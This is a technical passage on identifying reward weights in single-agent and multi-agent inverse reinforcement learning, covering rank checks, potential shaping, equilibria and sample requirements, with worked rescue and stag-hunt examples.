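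If the rank falls short, there is a nonzero vector u for which u · φ(s, a) equals c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′) for some function c. Adding any multiple of u to the weights then leaves the policy unchanged. So the weights are identifiable, given β, exactly when no combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. A standard linear algebra routine will also find the vectors u, which the analyst can use to see which weights to distrust.

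A one-step choice with β = 1 illustrates the check. Action A searches a room and evacuates the victim in it, so its features are (1, 1). Action B does nothing and has features (0, 0). Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all make A worth 2 and B worth 0, so the agent chooses A with probability 0.88 under each. No steps follow the choice, so the value block of M is a single column of −1s. M has two rows and three columns, so its rank can't reach 3.

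Now add action C, which searches the room without evacuating anyone and has features (1, 0). M becomes a square matrix of rank 3, and the three weight vectors predict different behaviour:

| Weights (search, evacuation) | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| (0, 2) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The analyst can calculate the weights directly from A, B and C. The weight on searching is log(C/B), and the weight on evacuating is log(A/C).

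If the features are linearly independent and some action, such as waiting, has zeros for all its features in every state, the check always passes. This is because I − γT_a is invertible, so a shaping term that is zero for one action in every state has to be zero everywhere. But the guarantee depends on an assumption built into the feature list, that waiting earns zero reward in every state, even in a room full of smoke. If that assumption is false, the analyst will recover unique but incorrect weights.

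Rolland and colleagues show how much known features can help identify a reward, using a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions. With data from two environments, the rank was only 552, but recovering an unrestricted reward up to a constant required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the rank reached the required 803, and they recovered the weights exactly.

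They also warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. An analyst who estimates those probabilities from data will often find that M has full rank only because of noise. The analyst can instead check the smallest singular value of the estimated M, which measures how close its columns are to being linearly dependent. By an argument adapted from Rolland and colleagues to one environment, the true matrix has full rank if that value exceeds γε√|A|, where ε is the largest error in any T_a (in spectral norm) and |A| is the number of actions.

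### Features whose weights are invisible

Analysts can easily add a shaping term to the feature list by accident. Suppose one feature measures a rescuer's progress as the current distance to the exit minus γ times the next distance. With γ = 0.9, a rescuer who starts three steps away and walks straight out makes progress of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, for a discounted total of 3. If the rescuer first steps the wrong way, the progress is −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the discounted total is again 3. Every route to the exit gives the same total, so a rescuer with a weight of 100 on progress behaves exactly like one with a weight of 0.

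A similar problem arises with features the agent can't influence. A rescuer may hate the rain, but if its actions don't affect the weather or how long it stays outside, a feature for rain adds the same amount to the value of every action. Rolland and colleagues prove a stronger result for unrestricted rewards. If part of the state evolves independently of the agent, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant.

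Different weights can also produce the same behaviour when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a reward depends on the next state, only its average over next states affects the policy. If every search has a 30% chance of finding a victim, a weight of 3 on finding a victim has the same effect as a weight of 0.9 on searching. The analyst can't tell the two apart unless the chance varies between locations.

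A constant reward is also a shaping term if the task never ends, since adding k to the reward at every step adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every action. This matters when there is one feature per action, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. Adding 5 to every weight then adds 5 to the reward at every step, which doesn't change the behaviour. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same behaviour as weights of 6, 7 and 8, so the demonstrations can't determine the ratios between the weights. Dropping one of the features removes this ambiguity but fixes that action's weight at zero.

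The constant does affect behaviour when the agent can end the episode early. Suppose the rescuer can make one last search, worth 1, or leave at once, worth 0, and each step inside the building earns an extra k. At β = 1 it searches with probability 0.73 if k = 0, 0.88 if k = 1 and 0.50 if k = −1, so an analyst can detect a dislike of spending time inside. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, the potential must be zero in terminal states, which rules out the constant potential that would otherwise hide k. To apply the rank check to such a task, the analyst leaves out the terminal state's rows and column, because that state's value is known to be zero.

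### Why the scale of the weights is unknown

Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves a softmax policy unchanged, so a fit recovers only the product of β and the weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, includes this equivalence among the basic limits on inferring rewards from choices. The theorem of Cao and colleagues avoids this limit only because it assumes β is known.

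This makes comparisons between agents risky. If one rescuer's fitted weights are (1, 3) and another's are (2, 6), the second may care twice as much about everything or may make fewer mistakes. Kang shows that the softmax model is equivalent to *dynamic discrete choice*, a model from economics in which the agent makes no mistakes but responds to random influences that the analyst can't see. The two models predict the same trajectories, so the larger weights might instead mean only that fewer hidden influences affected the second rescuer.

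### Tasks with a deadline

Deadlines can remove most of the freedom in v. At the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, they depend on two steps of reward, and so on. Changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches therefore help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. For example, a rescuer who values progress will move towards the exit on the last step even if it can't get there in time, whereas one who doesn't has no reason to.

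Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) turned this into a computable test in *Learning True Objectives*. For a task of fixed length, they write one equation for each combination of state, action and time step. The reward is the same at every time step, but each step has its own value function. In a 25-cell grid with four actions and 15 steps, this gives up to 1,500 equations for 475 unknowns. The reward changes that leave the policy unaffected form a linear space, which a program can compute in polynomial time. If the only changes in that space add the same constant to every reward, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

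In their basic 5 × 5 grid, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it where it is. With a horizon of 15 steps, the whole reward table can be identified up to a constant, without any features. With an infinite horizon, 25 degrees of freedom would remain.

The result depends on details of the grid. If the agent can never stay in the same cell, the reward is no longer identifiable. The proofs of Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because, on a grid coloured like a chessboard, such an agent alternates between black and white cells. Adding a constant to the rewards on black cells and subtracting 1/γ times that constant on white cells therefore changes the total equally for every trajectory from a given start. When Shehab and colleagues added barriers to two other grids, the rewards in a strip of cells next to the barrier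 could no longer be identified.

They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of two features, the negative distances to a burger joint and a charging station. This means the analyst only needs to consider changes to the reward that are also weighted sums of these features. In three of four placements of the landmarks, every such change altered the policy, so the weights could be recovered exactly, given the noise level.

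In the remaining placement, the reward is identifiable only up to a constant, because some weighted sum of the two distances has the same nonzero value in every cell. For example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners of the grid, the two distances always add up to 8. Adding 1 to both weights then lowers every reward by 8, which does not change behaviour in a task of fixed length. An agent that only wants a burger, with weights (1, 0), would therefore behave exactly like one with weights (2, 1).

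An analyst can rely on a deadline only if the agent knows about it and plans for it, and the reward stays the same throughout. Cao and colleagues show that the original ambiguity returns if the reward may change over time. The method also requires a separate estimate of the policy at each time step, which leaves less demonstration data for each estimate.

### Weights that are barely identifiable

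Weights can pass the rank check and still be nearly impossible to estimate. The trajectory-level model from the previous section, with deterministic dynamics and β = 1, shows how this happens. The slope of the average log-likelihood L(w) is the demonstrated feature counts minus the predicted ones. Differentiating again gives the curvature,

second derivative of L = −Cov(μ(τ)),

the negative of the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. If a count hardly varies between trajectories, the likelihood is nearly flat in the direction of its weight, and very different weights fit almost equally well.

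With n trajectories, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse of n Cov(μ(τ)). For a feature whose count is uncorrelated with the others, this gives

standard error ≈ 1 / (√n × standard deviation of the count).

Suppose an event happens once in 5% of trajectories and never in the rest. Its count then has a standard deviation of 0.22. With 16 trajectories, the standard error of its weight is 1/(4 × 0.22), or about 1.1, so a true weight of 1 would be hard to distinguish from 0 or 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 2,100 trajectories.

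Even the figure of 1.1 is optimistic, because there is a 44% chance that the event never happens in 16 trajectories, in which case the best-fitting weight is minus infinity. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps will instead return some large negative number, which an analyst could easily mistake for a strong aversion.

When two counts are strongly correlated, their weights are hard to estimate separately, even if both counts vary a lot. Suppose each count has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. After 16 trajectories, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of about 0.25, but the difference between the weights has a standard error of about 1.6. The analyst would know how much the agent values the two things together but very little about which one it prefers. Actions A and B, without C, are the extreme case, with a correlation of 1.

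The progress feature's weight becomes barely identifiable if the analyst leaves γ out of the feature's definition and subtracts the next distance from the current one. On its own, this version passes the rank check whenever the agent's γ is below 1, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted totals for the direct route and the detour are nearly equal, at 2.97 and 2.90. If the rescuer takes each route half the time, the totals have a standard deviation of about 0.035, and the same formula gives the weight a standard error of about 7 after 16 trajectories.

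Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the exact and approximate cases. For linear rewards, they prove that the directions with zero curvature are exactly the unidentifiable ones, and that these directions don't depend on the true weights. They also prove that the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But they multiply the error in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so a large error along a nearly flat direction adds little to the total. This measure is sensible for imitating the agent but misleading for reporting its values.

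A better algorithm can't do much about this. With deterministic dynamics and a correct behaviour model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no estimator can improve on their rate by more than a logarithmic factor. When transitions are random, the covariance of the counts overstates how much the demonstrations reveal about the weights, because some of the variation comes from chance and carries no information about what the agent wants.

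Near-ambiguity can also remain even when the data are more varied. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two environments, in which the agent's action affects what happens next in only one state of the second environment. A rank condition holds however small that effect is, yet an agent trained on the recovered reward can perform poorly under the true reward.

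### What normalisation does

When several rewards fit equally well, an analyst can add a rule, called a *normalisation*, that selects one of them. Economists often set the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to any rule that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state, and proves that exactly one reward satisfies the rule and produces the observed softmax policy.

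A normalisation can select a unique answer without making it correct. With only actions A and B available, the data support every pair of weights that sums to 2. Setting the evacuation weight to zero selects (2, 0), and setting the search weight to zero selects (0, 2). A small penalty on the sum of squared weights selects (1, 1). Running the feature-matching update from (0, 0) also selects (1, 1), although the analyst may not realise that this is a normalisation. A normalisation adds information only if the analyst has an independent reason to believe it, such as a record of the actual losses from doing nothing.

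*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that all rewards consistent with a softmax policy imply the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the transitions and discount factor stay the same. An analyst can therefore use any of these rewards to judge whether a new search procedure would suit the rescuer better than its current one in the same building.

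According to the paper, the normalisation does matter when the dynamics or discount factor change, or when the reward itself is being interpreted. A new action can also matter. Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the choices between A and B equally well but predict different behaviour once C is available.

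## What changes when several agents act

When a softmax agent acts alone, its policy determines an unrestricted reward table except for one free number per state. With partners, the policy leaves much more of the table undetermined, because the agent chooses before it knows what the others will do. Its choices depend on its reward averaged over the others' possible actions, so they don't show the reward for each combination of actions.

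### The policy reveals only an average

Take two agents, and write μ for agent 1's policy and ν for its partner's. If Q(s, a, b) is the value to agent 1 of the joint action (a, b), then the value of its own action a is

Q̄(s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. A softmax agent picks a with probability proportional to exp(β Q̄(s, a)). From here the algebra is the same as for a single agent, and Freihaut and Ramponi arrive at

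Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = (1/β) log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V is agent 1's value function and P̄ is the transition rule averaged over the partner's actions. The reward appears only on the left, inside an average. Two rewards with the same average predict the same policy, however much they differ on individual joint actions.

In a grid with 25 states and two agents with four actions each, agent 1's reward table has 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 entries. Its policy has only 75 independent probabilities, which leaves 325 numbers free, compared with 25 for a lone agent. Each additional partner with four actions makes the table four times larger but adds no probabilities to agent 1's policy.

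Linear features reduce the problem to a manageable size. The average of w · φ is w · φ̄, where φ̄ stands for the partner-averaged features, so the one-agent rank check from the previous section carries over. For each of agent 1's actions, the analyst puts the partner-averaged features in a table F̄_a and the averaged transition probabilities in a matrix T̄_a, and then stacks the blocks

[F̄_a, −(I − γT̄_a)].

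Given β, the weights are identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank d + |S|, the number of features plus the number of states.

Running the check on the original features, with one block for each joint action, instead of on the averaged features can give the wrong answer. Each row of the averaged matrix is a weighted average of rows from the joint-action matrix, so averaging can lower the rank but never raise it.

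### How averaging loses a weight

Suppose agent 1 has a single turn, in which it can either help its partner lift rubble or search elsewhere. The lift succeeds only if both help. Agent 1's reward has weight w1 on joint success and weight w2 on its own helping, and searching earns 0. The partner helps half the time.

If agent 1 helps, the average features are 0.5 for joint success and 1 for its own helping. With β = 1, the log-odds of helping are therefore

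0.5 w1 + w2.

Weights of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (4, −1) all make this equal to 1, so agent 1 helps with probability 0.73 under each. An agent with weights (2, 0) cares only about getting the rubble lifted. One with (0, 1) likes helping and does not care whether the lift succeeds, while one with (4, −1) cares a great deal about success and dislikes helping. An analyst could not tell which of these weights agent 1 has, however long they watched this pair.

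The original features, joint success and agent 1's helping, are not redundant, because they differ whenever agent 1 helps alone. But agent 1 can choose only whether to help, not whether its partner helps too. With this partner, each attempt has a one-half chance of joint success, so the two averaged features are proportional.

A partner whose behaviour varies with the situation can break this proportionality. Suppose the partner helps half the time in clear rooms and 90% of the time in smoky ones, agent 1 knows this, and its weights are the same in both. The log-odds of helping in a smoky room are 0.9 w1 + w2, which gives probabilities of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.93 for the three weight vectors. The rank is now high enough to determine both weights. (Pairing agent 1 with a different partner works for the same reason, and the next section covers it.)

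Weights on the partner's own actions are harder to recover. If a feature in agent 1's reward depends only on whether the partner helps, its average is the same whatever agent 1 does this turn, so its weight has no effect on agent 1's choice. In a longer task, the weight can affect agent 1's choices if agent 1 can steer towards states where the partner tends to help.

### Shared rewards

Averaging loses nothing if one controller with one reward chooses both agents' actions. The controller can compare "both help" directly with "only agent 1 helps", so its choices carry separate information about each joint action. With the same two features and β = 1, the three weight vectors give very different frequencies:

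| Weights (joint success, agent 1 helping) | Both help | Only agent 1 helps | Only the partner helps | Neither helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| (4, −1) | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

This only helps if the team acts as a single decision-maker. An analyst who fits a single controller to agents who decide separately can get a confident answer that is badly wrong, as in the earlier evacuation example.

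A shared reward can also narrow down the weights when the agents decide separately, because the same weights must fit both agents' choices. Since agent 1 helps 73% of the time, the partner's log-odds of helping are 0.73 w1. (The partner's choice doesn't affect whether agent 1 helps, so w2 drops out.) The partner would help 81% of the time under (2, 0), 50% under (0, 1) and 95% under (4, −1). It helps half the time, so only (0, 1) fits of the three.

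The gain disappears when the agents are too alike. If w2 instead rewarded help from either agent, and both helped equally often, the partner's equation would be the same as agent 1's and the ambiguity would return.

### One equilibrium, many games

If the agents make no mistakes, their behaviour constrains the reward through inequalities instead of equations. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible set for a team as all the rewards under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. These inequalities compare agent 1's possible actions with each other only for the case where the partner follows its observed policy.

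A stag hunt illustrates the consequences. In this game, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare, and do best if they choose the same. Suppose the analyst sees both hunt stag every time. Any rewards fit this data if neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. Both of the alternative rewards below, which come from the paper, meet that condition. In each cell, player 1's reward comes first.

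| Player 1, player 2 | True rewards | Alternative I | Alternative II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium. Under Alternative I it isn't, because each player prefers stag whatever the other does. Alternative II has two new equilibria, in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An engineer who trained a new team on Alternative II might end up with a pair that never coordinates, which in the true game earns both players nothing.

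In longer tasks this can lead to large losses. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which the agents' first joint action permanently determines which state they stay in. If their actions match, each agent earns 1 at every later step, and if they don't, each earns 0. They then give a reward that is consistent with one observed equilibrium but also makes mismatching an equilibrium. With γ = 0.9, an agent stuck in a mismatch could have gained 11 or 12 in total by changing its first action. Their theorem is stated for any method that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but the proof gives only one bad choice, so it's safer to read the theorem as showing what can go wrong. They suggest looking for a method that picks a reward under which the observed equilibrium is the only one.

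They also consider a stricter definition, under which a reward must rationalise every equilibrium of the true game. This definition would exclude both alternatives in the table. But to apply it, the analyst would need to know all the equilibria, and a team normally shows only the one it plays.

### Explaining play without capturing the game

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same problem when reducing the multi-agent case to one agent. They prove that the observed play is approximately an equilibrium under the learned rewards. For one-shot games, they prove the stronger result that if each agent trains on its learned reward against its partners' demonstrated play, the resulting policies are approximately an equilibrium under the *true* rewards.

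The learned rewards can explain play very well. In Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and another pushes it away, an agent could gain only 0.067 on average by deviating from the learned policies, compared with 0.011 for the demonstrators' policies and 41 for random play.

But as Fu and colleagues point out, the method learns only one row of each agent's payoff matrix, or a weighted average of rows, corresponding to what the partners did. The other entries can take any value. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for the same junction and each wants the other to swerve. Fu and colleagues report that the method can turn this into a game of cooperation.

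One proposed test checks whether a learned reward would hold up with new partners. For every possible partner policy, the best total an agent can achieve under the learned reward must be within ε of the best total under the true one. This is the right kind of robustness to test for, but passing doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 for matching its partner's action and another gets 1 for doing the opposite. If the partner picks the first of two actions with probability q, the highest average reward either agent can get is the larger of q and 1 − q. The two rewards therefore match perfectly under the test, although the agents would make opposite choices. A more useful test would compare how the learned and true rewards rank the agent's own actions against each partner.

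### What noise adds

As with a lone agent, softmax play reveals more than error-free play. For example, suppose a stag hunter's true reward is A = 3 when its partner also hunts stag and C = 0 when the partner hunts hare. A hare hunter's true rewards in the same two cases are B = 0 and D = 1.

Suppose player 1 has an inverse temperature of 0.5 and player 2 has one of 1. At the quantal response equilibrium, player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2 does so 89% of the time. The analyst knows both inverse temperatures and knows that the players share the same four rewards. Write x for B − A, the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts stag, and y for D − C, the same advantage when the partner hunts hare. Dividing player 1's log-odds of hunting hare by its inverse temperature gives

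0.89x + 0.11y = −2.58,

and the same step for player 2 gives

0.78x + 0.22y = −2.14.

(The right-hand sides come from unrounded probabilities.) Solving the pair gives x ≈ −3 and y ≈ 1, which are the true differences. The analyst has learned that each player wants to do what the other does, and how strongly. The two equations differ only because the players differ in noise and so behave differently. If the players had the same inverse temperature and hunted stag equally often, both would give the same equation.

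The four rewards themselves remain unknown. Adding 10 to both C and D changes neither difference, so the players would behave as before, but they would earn 10 or 11 when the partner hunts hare and at most 3 when the partner hunts stag. The analyst can therefore work out how each player responds to the other, but not which outcome the players would like best.

Even this much depends on assuming that both players share the same rewards. Without that assumption, each player has two unknown reward differences but supplies only one equation. Player 1's equation also holds if the reward for hare is 1 higher than for stag against a stag hunter and over 30 lower against a hare hunter. Player 2's holds if the reward for hare is 1 higher in the first case and about 13 lower in the second. Under those rewards, each player wants to choose the opposite of what the other chooses.

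In 10,000 simulations, Freihaut and Ramponi picked a reward consistent with the observed equilibrium and checked whether it created new equilibria. When the observed behaviour was softmax play, they found no new pure equilibria, and the recovered rewards correlated better with the true rewards than when the observed behaviour was a Nash equilibrium. Their framework assumes limits on the size of rewards, which may explain part of this. In the stag hunt, if a player's rewards can differ by at most 6, the equations imply that each player prefers to hunt stag when the other does, which rules out equilibria where one hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

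Freihaut and Ramponi still claim in their published abstract that the equilibrium under softmax play is unique, but the stag hunt, like the evacuation turn, can have three. If both hunters have β = 5, they hunt stag with probabilities of about 0.008, 0.17 and nearly 1 at these equilibria. The equation linking reward to policy holds at each equilibrium, so the analyst can still use it whichever one the team plays. Predicting behaviour from the recovered reward is harder, because the analyst has to say which equilibrium the team will reach.

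### Several equilibria for the same weights

Multiple equilibria can also distort the estimated weights if the data come from more than one team. In the evacuation turn, with weights of 3 for an evacuation and 1 for a search, agents at β = 4 evacuate about 2% of the time at one equilibrium and almost always at another. If half the teams in a dataset have settled on each, agents evacuate 51% of the time on average. An analyst who knows β and the value of a search, and who treats 51% as everybody's policy, will conclude that an evacuation is worth about 2 rather than 3.

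Looking at joint actions can expose this mistake. Both agents evacuate in about half of all rounds. If each evacuated independently with a probability of 51%, both would evacuate in only about a quarter.

Analysts often handle multiple equilibria by assuming a *selection rule*, such as "teams always reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone". The answer can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose error-free agents play the evacuation turn many times, and the value of a search is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. The agents know the value in each round, but the analyst knows only its distribution. The agents play a pure equilibrium in every round, and both evacuate in 60% of rounds.

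Searching together is always an equilibrium, because an agent who tries to evacuate alone earns nothing. Evacuating together is an equilibrium only when the evacuation weight w is at least the value of a search. For w up to 4, that happens in a fraction w/4 of rounds. The analyst can try different rules:

- If teams evacuate whenever that is an equilibrium, w is 2.4.
- If they evacuate only when it would also be the better choice against a partner who flips a coin, w is 4.8.
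- If they evacuate in 80% of the rounds where that is an equilibrium, w is 3.

All three fit the data perfectly. Without a rule, the analyst can conclude only that w is at least 2.4, since a lower weight would make evacuation an equilibrium too rarely. An upper bound would require rounds in which evacuating is the only equilibrium, for example because one agent can do it alone.

Reporting the bound is standard in the branch of econometrics surveyed in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020). A model that predicts several outcomes without specifying which will occur is *incomplete*. The *sharp identification region* is the set of all parameter values that could have produced the observed frequencies under some way of completing the model. When that set is hard to compute, an analyst can use a larger *outer region* that contains it. Molinari is sceptical of assumptions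 made mainly because they produce a single answer, and recommends showing how each assumption changes the set. For a team, that would mean reporting w ≥ 2.4 first and then the narrower results under particular selection rules.

### Separable rewards

Some restrictions on the reward make averaging harmless. A reward is *separable* if it is the sum of a term for the agent's own action and a term for its partner's:

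R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b).

Averaging over the partner's actions leaves R_A unchanged and reduces R_B to a single number for each state. In a one-turn task, agent 1's log-odds therefore identify the differences in R_A between its own actions, whoever the partner is, but give no information about R_B.

For longer tasks, Freihaut and Ramponi use two environments with different dynamics and the same partner policy. Their rank condition determines the sum of R_A and the average of R_B in each state. An agent that dislikes smoky rooms can have the same sum as one that dislikes what its partner does in them, so their claim that the condition makes R_A identifiable up to a constant is slightly too strong.

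They give another condition for environments in which the partner's policy differs, but no data can satisfy it. It requires that adding a constant to the reward be the only kind of change to the unknowns that leaves the equations intact, and there is always at least one other. Suppose a reward for the partner's actions has an average that is higher with partner 2 than with partner 1, by the same amount k in every state. Adding this reward to R_B and subtracting its average under partner 1 from R_A leaves agent 1's average reward unchanged with partner 1 and raises it by k at every step with partner 2. Agent 1's behaviour stays the same with both partners, because a constant gain doesn't affect it.

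Separability is an awkward assumption for a team because it excludes any feature that depends on the combination of agents' actions, such as a completed evacuation or a successful lift. These are usually the features whose weights the analyst most wants to recover.

### Zero-sum rewards

In a zero-sum game, one weight vector must again fit both players' choices, but it enters their payoffs with opposite signs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses this to test whether the weights can be identified. Suppose player 1 has m actions, player 2 has n, and player 1's payoff is w · φ(a, b). Comparing the frequency of each player's first action with the frequencies of that player's other actions gives m − 1 equations for player 1 and n − 1 for player 2. Each equation is linear in w, and its coefficients are differences between features averaged over the opponent's actions. With d features and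 β known, the weights are identifiable exactly when the stacked equations have rank d.

When each player has five actions, there are 8 equations, which could be enough to identify three feature weights but not an unrestricted payoff matrix with 25 entries. The linear features therefore make identification possible here, and the zero-sum assumption doubles the number of equations. When the payoff is both zero-sum and separable, player 1's choices reveal the differences in R_A and player 2's reveal the differences in R_B. Together, these differences determine a one-turn payoff matrix up to a constant, without any features.

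If the test succeeds, the paper's method estimates both players' action frequencies and solves the equations by least squares. The squared error in the payoff matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of rounds, and grows with m² + n². If the test fails, the method returns the set of all weight vectors that nearly satisfy the equations and whose length is below a limit the analyst chooses in advance.

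For agent 1 in the rubble example, this would give a narrow strip around the line 0.5 w1 + w2 = 1. More data would narrow the strip but not shorten it, because only the analyst's limit determines where it ends.

For sequential games, the method first recovers the values of joint actions at each step, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. The method requires the action values to be linear in the features, which is a stronger assumption than a linear reward.

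A team with a shared reward also has one weight vector and two sets of equations, so the same rank test works with one sign changed. But the analyst must be confident that the agents share a reward. If each agent has its own weights, the number of unknowns doubles along with the number of equations, so there are no more equations per unknown than with a single agent.

### How much data a feasible set takes

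When the weights are not identifiable, an analyst can at best estimate the feasible set accurately. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) worked out how many observations this takes in one-shot games with two players, n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. They measure error as the largest distance from any payoff matrix in either the true or the estimated set to the nearest matrix in the other set.

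For exact Nash equilibria, no amount of data is enough in general to estimate the feasible set, because one rare action can change the set abruptly, as it can for a single agent. If an explorer evacuates only once in a million rounds, the analyst would need about a million rounds to see it happen, and evacuations could always be rarer than that.

The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some known probability p_min. To get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of rounds needed is then of the order of

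log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first part is the number of samples needed to see every action the players use, and the second is the number needed to estimate the frequencies. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first part is about 300.

Barbara and colleagues also treat *approximate* equilibria, in which no player can gain more than α by deviating. This tolerance removes the sudden jump, because a very rare action no longer forces an exact equality. The number of rounds needed is on the order of (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), at least when ε is small. It grows as α shrinks, and at α = 0.01 it is 100 times (n + log(1/δ)) / ε². In both the exact and approximate cases, their simple method is nearly as efficient as possible. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns every payoff matrix that makes those frequencies an equilibrium.

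For softmax agents in sequential games, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a number of samples proportional to |S||A||B| / (ε²Δ⁴) suffices, where |A| and |B| are the two agents' numbers of actions and Δ is the lowest probability with which either agent takes any action. Halving Δ multiplies this number by 16. The product of action counts grows exponentially with the number of agents. Freihaut and Ramponi also assume that the analyst can sample any state and joint action at will, which someone working from recorded team trajectories can't do.

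These results concern how accurately the analyst can estimate the feasible set, which may still be very large. Barbara and colleagues suggest estimating the whole set first and adding assumptions later. Linear features would be a natural assumption to add, but the error guarantee may not hold afterwards. They found no simple way to turn a good estimate of the general feasible set into a good estimate of its zero-sum part, and had to analyse zero-sum games separately. Restricting the set to linear rewards may be no easier.

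## Collecting demonstrations that tell the weights apart

When several weight vectors fit the demonstrations equally well, the most direct remedy is to observe the same agent in a setting where those weights predict different behaviour. In the rubble example, agent 1 helps in 73% of turns under each of three weight vectors when its partner helps half the time. Suppose it now gets a second partner who helps 90% of the time. Its log-odds of helping become 0.9 w1 + w2, as in the smoky rooms, and the three vectors no longer agree:

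| Weights (joint success, agent 1 helping) | Partner helps 50% | Partner helps 90% | Partner never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (4, −1) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The analyst can now calculate the weights. Subtracting the log-odds with the first partner from the log-odds with the second leaves 0.4 w1, and w2 follows from either equation.

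More turns with the first partner could not tell the weights apart. After 10,000 of them, the analyst would know 0.5 w1 + w2 with a standard error of about 0.02 but still could not estimate w1. If the true weights are (2, 0), 100 turns with each of the two partners give w1 a standard error of about 0.9. This estimate is imprecise, but it improves with more data. Replacing the second partner with one who never helps reduces the error to about 0.6, because the two partners then differ more.

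The calculation assumes that agent 1's weights are the same with both partners and that agent 1 knows how often each partner helps. Suppose agent 1 has weights (2, 0), so it cares only about getting the rubble lifted, and it doesn't notice that its new partner helps more often. It keeps helping 73% of the time, and the analyst wrongly concludes that its weights are (0, 1), which would mean it doesn't care whether the rubble is lifted.

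### A rank check for two settings

In longer tasks, the analyst also has to rule out potential shaping, and a second environment can help with that. Suppose a softmax agent has the same reward in two environments, with transition matrices T¹_a and T²_a and discount factors γ1 and γ2. In each environment, the reward equals a known function of the policy plus a term with one free number per state. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward:

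(I − γ1 T¹_a) v¹ − (I − γ2 T²_a) v² = (1/β) [log π²(a | ·) − log π¹(a | ·)].

Stacking these equations for every action gives a linear system in 2|S| unknown values. Its rank can't reach 2|S|, because in a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in either environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1.

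They found this rank in all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. They also found it in two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often a move went astray (40% of the time in one and 20% in the other).

Changing only the discount factor can also be enough. The earlier progress feature, defined with a factor of 0.9, has the same total on every route for a rescuer with γ = 0.9. A rescuer with γ = 0.5 gets 2.0 from the direct route and 0.55 from the detour, so a weight on progress would affect that rescuer's choices. An experimenter can't easily make people less patient, but ending the task with a known probability at each step has much the same effect.

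For linear rewards, the system also includes the d feature weights as unknowns. The required rank depends on whether some weighted sum of the features equals 1 in every state for every action:

- If there is one, the features can express a constant reward. The reward is identifiable up to a constant when the rank is 2|S| + d − 1.
- If there isn't, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the weights exactly.

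Someone who wants ratios between weights should aim for the second case, because an unknown constant can leave the ratios undetermined, as it did with one feature per action.

Rolland and colleagues assume that the features are the same in both environments. A change of partner usually alters the partner-averaged features as well as the transitions. The analyst can handle this by stacking two kinds of rows,

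[F̄¹_a, −(I − γT̄¹_a), 0] and [F̄²_a, 0, −(I − γT̄²_a)],

where F̄¹_a and T̄¹_a contain the features and transition probabilities averaged over partner 1's actions, and F̄²_a and T̄²_a do the same for partner 2. Given β, the weights are identifiable exactly when the matrix has rank d + 2|S|. In the rubble example, it has four rows and four columns and its rank is 4. Each further partner adds another block of rows and another |S| to the required rank.

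### What no number of settings can reveal

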